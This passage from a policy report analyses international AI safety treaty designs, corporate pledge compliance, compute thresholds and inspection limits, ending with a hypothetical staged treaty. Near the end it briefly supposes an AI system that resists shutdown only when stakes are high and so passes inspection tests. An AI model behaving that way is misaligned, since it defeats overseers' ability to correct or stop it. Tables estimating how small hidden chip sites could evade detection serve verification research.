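Eighteen of 38 members could therefore carry a decision that the other 20 opposed or missed. Whether this gives the organisation the power that the conventional weapons treaty lacks depends on what the council can decide. Magliveras thinks the organisation could issue binding principles on AI without a new treaty, but the functions Magliveras lists, which are coordinating rules, building consensus and sharing good practice, suggest otherwise. An organisation normally needs a clear grant of power before its votes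 can bind members on a new subject.

The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026) reports that China was the first country to ratify. The low threshold lets the organisation start early, but Magliveras warns that its future would be in doubt if few other signatories ratified.

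### Declarations and calls in autumn 2026

During the UN General Assembly in September 2026, more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, summarises it as a call for "binding international government oversight" of frontier models (the most capable ones) instead of self-regulation by companies.

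This asks for more than either treaty provides, but it is only a request. A signatory that later opposed binding oversight could be accused of hypocrisy but not of a breach. Negotiators would still have to settle which models count as frontier models and what overseers could do, such as inspect training records, order tests or block a release. Governments that support "oversight" may disagree on all three of these powers.

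Singapore signed the declaration, and its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that he wanted governments to "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". This commits Singapore to very little, since a government can explore an idea and then reject it. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

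Balakrishnan was more specific about what the safeguards should do. In the speech, he asked for rigorous tests before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He suggested that a new institution might set common technical standards, and compared shared rules to traffic lights, which people understand the same way in New York and Beijing. Drivers agree about a red light because its instruction is exact, so the comparison supports precise rules better than it supports a framework convention.

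The **Paris Call** for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The caveat on testing is the same as in the Council of Europe's convention. The promise to share alerts is somewhat easier to check, because an incident that became public without an alert would suggest that a signatory may have broken it, though a company could still reply that the incident wasn't serious.

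Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a "globally inclusive framework" for managing the dangers of AI (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The deadline is precise, but "framework" could mean a treaty, a set of voluntary principles or a plan for more talks, so governments could meet the deadline by agreeing to very little. A year would be fast even for a vague treaty, since the 1992 climate convention took about 15 months to negotiate. Guterres is stepping down, so his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline.

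The UN has bodies that could prepare a treaty text. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026, where a new scientific panel presented a preliminary report on AI's risks and opportunities (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). Writing in August, Magliveras doubted that the Dialogue or the panel could produce binding rules and saw no discussion of a treaty at the UN. Such discussion began to emerge a month later with Singapore's suggestion.

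Voluntary wording sometimes attracts many signatures, but it isn't enough on its own. Representatives of more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed voluntary principles after a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). The Paris Call was no more binding, but it attracted only six countries.

In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. None of the official texts above sets such red lines.

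### How companies kept earlier pledges

The best evidence on compliance with vague AI promises comes from companies. In July 2023 the White House began collecting voluntary commitments from AI developers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the disclosures of 16 companies using a detailed guide based on the eight commitments. The average score was 53 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 per cent.

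The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They had promised to invest in security without saying how much. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54 per cent (17 × 16 ÷ 5), close to the average for all the commitments, so the low score comes mostly from companies that published nothing relevant. Because the study measures disclosure, some of these companies may have had good security but not described it, since describing defences can help an attacker. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to publish evidence that others can verify.

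The Seoul commitments of May 2024 addressed severe risks more directly. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". In the extreme, a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

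The duty to publish was easy to check. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, the evaluation organisation METR counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published a safety framework. The content of the frameworks is harder to assess. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

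A company could get one of these low scores and still keep its commitments, because the Seoul text let each company choose its own thresholds. Even a framework that an aircraft safety engineer would consider useless could comply. Publishing a document is much easier than managing a catastrophic risk, so the difference between 60 per cent and 8–35 per cent doesn't measure the effect of precise wording.

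Vague wording affected a 2025 complaint against Google. The company released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge, which promised public transparency but set no deadline for reports on individual models. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. It had earlier explained the delay by calling the release "experimental". A rule requiring a report at least 30 days before anyone outside the company could use a model would have made that explanation much harder to defend.

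### The United States and China

The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention in September 2024 under President Biden. GPPi considered ratification under President Trump "highly unlikely" and warned that other states might follow its example. As a signatory, the United States still must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but the wording is so loose that a breach would be hard to show.

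The Trump administration objects to international forums for governing AI, not just to particular texts, so looser wording is unlikely to win its support. In February 2025 the United States declined to sign a summit declaration in Paris that contained no binding rules. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the United States voted with Paraguay against the membership of the UN's new scientific panel, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2.

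China supports international institutions for AI, especially ones that share the technology. *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in the version published by Xinhua, calls AI an "international public good". According to Cao and Sun, a foreign ministry spokesman said in November 2026 that the priorities of the organisation in Shanghai were practical cooperation and training for developing countries. This position on governance doesn't commit China to any limit on its own developers.

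The organisation also gives China influence over technical standards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that most of the members have limited AI technology of their own, and leaves open whether they will shape the organisation's standards or adopt Chinese ones. Of the 37 members that SESEC lists, only Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe's convention. The two treaties' memberships therefore barely overlap, which would make it harder to turn either into a global agreement.

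About a third of the countries at a summit on military AI agreed to a declaration on its use in war, but the United States and China both opted out, according to Reuters' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The two governments have begun to work on a direct dialogue about AI safety, which Garekar described in September 2026 as still at an early stage. An agreement between them could be narrower and more precise than anything in the table, because negotiators would have only two governments to satisfy. Cold War arms control treaties became very detailed for a similar reason, but the rivals that signed them could count each other's missiles.

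## Ways to stage binding AI safety obligations

Governments that want a binding AI treaty have to choose which duties to make precise at the outset and which to leave for later, and whether to begin with every country or only a few. The main proposals combine these choices in four ways.

| Design | Order of steps | Who must join | What is firm from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid framework convention | A convention, then protocols listed in its text | As many states as possible | Duties that states already agree on, with basic checks |
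| Framework and safety protocol together | Both at once, with other protocols later | All states for the framework, a core group at first for the protocol | Licensing and new institutions, but not the risk limits |
| Precise agreement among a few | Trust-building, trial inspections, then limits | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Numerical limits on training and on unmonitored chips |
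| Standards first | Common tests, then perhaps a treaty | Nobody | Test methods, with no legal duty to use them |

### A framework convention with some firm duties

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas propose a single convention covering most international questions about AI. Where states already agree, it would contain specific duties and ways to enforce them. On other questions, it would contain broad commitments that protocols would spell out. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste took this approach, regulating shipments in detail but leaving liability to a protocol.

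They want a single convention partly because they fear that the United States and its allies will write a treaty on the safety of AI models, while China and many developing countries write a rival one on sharing the benefits. Something similar has begun to happen, since the Council of Europe's convention and the organisation in Shanghai have almost no members in common.

The convention would list protocols that its members had to negotiate, perhaps by set dates. An international body would start checking compliance at once. Members could also require compliance for access to their markets or to some of the benefits of AI.

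Villalobos and Maas raise a serious objection to their own plan. Governments choose a framework because they can't agree on firm rules, so they will probably struggle to agree on the protocols too, and AI may do harm before they finish. They propose putting some firm duties in the convention itself. This helps only where governments agree, which they do most easily on things they already do.

Villalobos and Maas suggest, as possible common ground, a ban on highly advanced AI systems that could plan far ahead, might pursue unintended goals, or would be very easy to misuse. But companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a ban on planning would be much harder for governments to accept than it may have seemed in 2024.

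### A framework and a safety protocol together

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, want governments to adopt a framework and a first protocol on AI safety as soon as possible. Their paper comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The framework would set aims, principles and a conference of the parties. The protocol would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to the world:

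- **Negligible risk.** No common rules apply.
- **Manageable risk.** Developers and users need a licence. National regulators could issue it, but under common standards, which might include outside safety tests.
- **Tolerable risk.** Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system.
- **Unacceptable risk.** Nobody may develop the system until adequate safeguards exist.

A political council would set the boundaries between these tiers, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would write standards and monitor compliance, and another body would settle disputes.

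The protocol's central duty would forbid states to allow any AI system that poses an "unacceptable risk to global public safety", a phrase that is vague until the council defines it. On the scales that Abbott and colleagues use, this design makes up for low precision with high delegation, much as the Sherman Act relies on American courts to interpret its vague terms.

The council could express its limits as numbers. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out that regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage at a nuclear plant to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. A limit like this would need careful drafting. If it applied separately to each AI system, and five companies each ran one such system for ten years, the combined chance of a catastrophe could reach about 5 × 10 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in 200. Nobody can yet measure the risk from an AI system that precisely. Cass-Beggs and colleagues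 say the methods are in their infancy and suggest using the most cautious of the reasonable estimates.

Critics could fairly say that this asks too much too soon. Governments would have to hand their most powerful permitted systems to a joint laboratory, which is probably the hardest concession in the plan. Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that the cooperation they want is arguably unprecedented, but reply that the size of the danger gives states enormous incentives to cooperate and that a core group could start alone. The countries that started cutting sulphur emissions alone at least got cleaner air, whereas a country that held back its best AI might only fall behind a rival.

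### A precise agreement among a few states

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose starting with exact limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) until developers can build it safely.

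The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Developers have already exceeded the proposed training limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

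The draft also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. Such research is harder to define than a number of chips, and a technical body could revise the definition. It could also change the numerical limits, subject to a veto by a council initially made up of the United States and China. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

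Scher and colleagues concede that neither government wants such an agreement, but say the two could approach it in stages. In their illustration, the leaders first issue a joint declaration and start sharing some information. Their officials then set up secure lines and give notice of large training runs. After that, the two governments negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. So even the most precise of the four designs could begin with general promises, though between two governments instead of nearly 200.

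The two governments took a few steps like these in autumn 2026, none of which limits what either country may build. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that after a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November. That month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

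A deal between two countries would also leave out everyone else. Scher and colleagues expect most states to follow the two powers, and would pressure the rest with export controls and sanctions. As a last resort, their draft treaty authorises sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities, including those of states that never joined. Many governments would refuse to sign a treaty with that clause, and Scher and colleagues admit that they could have left the threat implicit.

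### Standards before law

Governments could also agree on how to test AI before they agree on any duty to test it. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, suggests that the UN's talks on AI produce a roadmap whose first annex would be a common framework for testing and evaluating the most capable models.

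Starting with a precise, non-binding standard requires no ratification, and experts can correct a bad test in weeks. The standard can also become law later, as the 1984 pledge on sulphur did.

A developer with something to hide can ignore a voluntary standard. If the standard is precise, outsiders can at least see who has failed to publish a required document, as they could with the publication deadline in the Seoul commitments. But a voluntary standard gives nobody the right to enter a building. The nonbinding tobacco guidelines seem to have influenced governments, but they were adopted under a binding treaty.

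A tested standard might be most useful in an emergency. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Governments would then write rules in a hurry, and Villalobos and Maas warn that a rushed treaty could lock in poor rules for decades. If a good standard were ready, governments could make it binding instead of drafting new rules.

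### How AI differs from earlier subjects

A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the most advanced AI is similarly concentrated in the United States and China. This makes it easier to bring the main producers together, but leaving others out still isn't safe. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

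Agreement is harder on AI than it was on CFCs because AI has military value, and no government feared that CFCs would help a rival win a war. The countries most worried about falling behind are also the ones whose participation matters most. Garekar reports that Singapore's foreign minister suggested a UN framework convention on AI but said in the same speech that it was too late to call for a halt because of "the superpower rivalry" and the money at stake.

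The limits of inspection affect which rules a treaty can usefully include. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could track new AI chips fairly well because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory these need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of an essential manufacturing machine.

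Chips already in use are harder to account for. The world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can usually spot a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusual cooling equipment. A site a tenth of that size has cooling like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Inspectors can't entirely rule out a deliberately hidden site with 100,000 chips, although hiding one would be difficult.

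The table shows how long a secret training run would take at each size if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of an H100's top speed.

| Chips at the site | Would satellites spot it? | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, unless well hidden | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless hidden | 3 days | 9.5 months |
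| 1,000 | Probably not | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | No | 9.5 months | 79 years |

Outsiders could probably monitor compliance with a limit of 10²⁶ operations, because breaking it would take either a large site or years of computing. A limit of 10²⁴ is equally precise, but a site that looks like a supermarket could exceed it in a month. The ban on more than 16 unmonitored chips addresses this, since 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But inspectors would then have to find every larger cluster, relying far more on sales records and informants than on satellites.

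Researchers don't agree on the right limit either. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Their figures on detection are also uncertain, because the 10,000-chip estimate comes from one study of satellite images and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also didn't examine how the United States and China would check on each other.

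Even at a declared site, inspectors have to determine what the chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to collect evidence of this without a processor that both sides trust, but it doesn't address undeclared chips.

Rules on the use of AI are even harder to verify, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Scher and colleagues warn that once a dangerous model exists, a treaty would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would be more invasive. A duty to test models "before release" would let a company use an untested model internally for months. A duty to give notice before training starts would apply earlier, when the developer still needs a large and visible site.

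### Treaty time and AI progress

AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A treaty limit on computing power would have to fall just as fast to keep covering equally capable models. The table applies this rate to the time that earlier treaty steps took.

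| Step | Time taken | Fall in the computing needed | Equivalent of a 10²⁶ run at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ozone adjustment taking effect | 6 months | 1.7-fold | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention | About 2 years | 9-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Adding novichoks to the chemical weapons lists | 27 months | 12-fold | 8.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Ozone, from adopting the convention to a protocol in force | 46 months | 67-fold | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
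| The same for the median of six framework treaties | 144.5 months | About 560,000-fold | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |

The two-year figure for the Council of Europe's talks comes from GPPi. The last row isn't a forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend could continue for twelve years. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold on its own.

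A site with 1,000 chips needs about eight years to train a model using 10²⁶ operations. After 46 months, the time the ozone treaties took, the same site could train an equally capable model in about six weeks at this rate of progress. Even a treaty that moved as fast as the ozone treaties would therefore come into force when cheating was much easier to hide.

AI may also be able to automate AI research well before there is a first protocol. Scher and colleagues cite median predictions by independent experts that range from 2028 to 2033, whereas the median pace implies a first protocol in 2039.

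### A worked example

The hypothetical treaty below shows how the parts of a staged treaty could fit together. In this example, governments adopt the treaty in December 2027, and it enters into force on 1 January 2029.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Reports | Each party shall report every site in its territory with more computing power than Annex A allows unreported, and give 60 days' notice of any training run above the Annex A limit. |
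| Inspections | Inspectors may visit a reported site at 48 hours' notice, and any other site that a party names at five days' notice. |
| Prohibitions | No party shall let an AI system of any kind order the use of a nuclear weapon. No party shall let anyone in its territory run an AI system, however built, that its operator cannot shut down. |
| Annex A | The reporting limit is 10,000 H100-equivalents. The training limit is 10²⁶ operations in 2029 and falls to a third of its previous level each January. A two-thirds vote can change either figure for every party after six months. |
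| Protocol | The parties shall adopt a protocol on safety tests by 31 December 2030. From 1 January 2032, a party that has not ratified it shall not allow any training run above the Annex A limit without the inspectors' approval. |

**Reports and inspections** are precise from the first day because they concern things outsiders can check. The best support for this comes from the equipment rules for oil tankers. The 10,000-chip limit follows the same logic, since satellites can usually find sites of that size.

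The tanker case is weaker support than it looks, because ports could detain ships and no country's naval power was at stake. The American government rejected biological weapons inspections partly to protect defence work and commercial secrets, and AI developers have plenty of both. Reports also need independent checks, as hidden CFC-11 production in China showed.

**The prohibitions** are general so that they cover systems nobody has invented yet. The Chemical Weapons Convention supports this choice, since its general ban covered novichoks long before its lists did. Canfil's experiment also supports it, though less clearly, because its broader text was partly vague. A government could still insist on its own reading, as the United States did over tear gas, and this treaty has no court to overrule it.

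Compliance with the nuclear rule would probably be excellent, but this would prove little, since Trump and Xi have already agreed on something close to it. The shutdown rule is more demanding. An inspector could test compliance by telling an operator to switch a system off, but a system that resisted shutdown only when the stakes were high would pass.

**Annex A** sets numerical limits that fall on a fixed schedule and that the parties can tighten by vote, as the ozone treaty did for CFCs. With such provisions in place, governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC use, less than three years after agreeing to halve it.

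The ozone treaty is only one case, though, and Gehring knew of no other treaty that had copied its voting rule by 2007. Industry soon had substitutes for CFCs, but a company has none for its most capable AI model. The voting rule may also deter the states that matter most from joining. Under a simple two-thirds rule, countries with no large AI developers could outvote the United States and China together. An AI treaty could avoid this by also requiring a majority among the states with reported sites, much as the ozone treaty requires separate majorities.

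The schedule is also constrained by what inspectors can detect. The training limit would fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations by January 2033, and a hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed that in about five weeks. The treaty could easily lower the reporting limit to 1,000 chips, but inspectors could enforce the new limit only if they had tracked chips from the factory since the treaty began. Governments would therefore have to start keeping those records well before the limit was lowered.

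**Setting a deadline for negotiating a protocol** has a mixed record. A required review led to the Kyoto Protocol, but negotiators on climate, biological weapons and pandemics have all missed deadlines.

The stated consequence is meant to change what happens when talks fail. Under most treaties, a government that blocks or ignores a protocol keeps the freedom it had before. Here, it would be bound by a rule it accepted when it ratified the treaty. The rule would apply to each party that hasn't ratified the protocol, so a government couldn't avoid it by voting for the protocol and then not ratifying it.

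Suppose a reluctant government values membership at 4, perhaps because members can buy advanced chips more easily. It would lose 2 by accepting the protocol and 5 under the interim rule.

| Choice | No stated consequence | With the consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and refuse the protocol | 4 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Stay and accept the protocol | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Leave the treaty | 0 | 0 |

The consequence makes accepting the protocol the government's best choice. If membership were worth only 1, accepting would give the government −1 and it would quit the treaty or never join, so the consequence works only if the treaty offers something members value too much to give up. The ozone treaty offered trade in the controlled chemicals. Villalobos and Maas suggest access to markets or AI benefits, but other members could hardly threaten to withhold advanced chips from the United States, which,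 with its allies, controls most of the supply.

This part of the treaty has the weakest evidence because none of the framework treaties compared had a clause quite like it. The closest precedent is at the World Trade Organization, where a ruling stands unless every member rejects it. Holding back the whole Pandemic Agreement didn't get its annex finished on time, but the delay only meant going longer without a new treaty, which governments may find easier to accept than a strict rule that takes effect on a known date.
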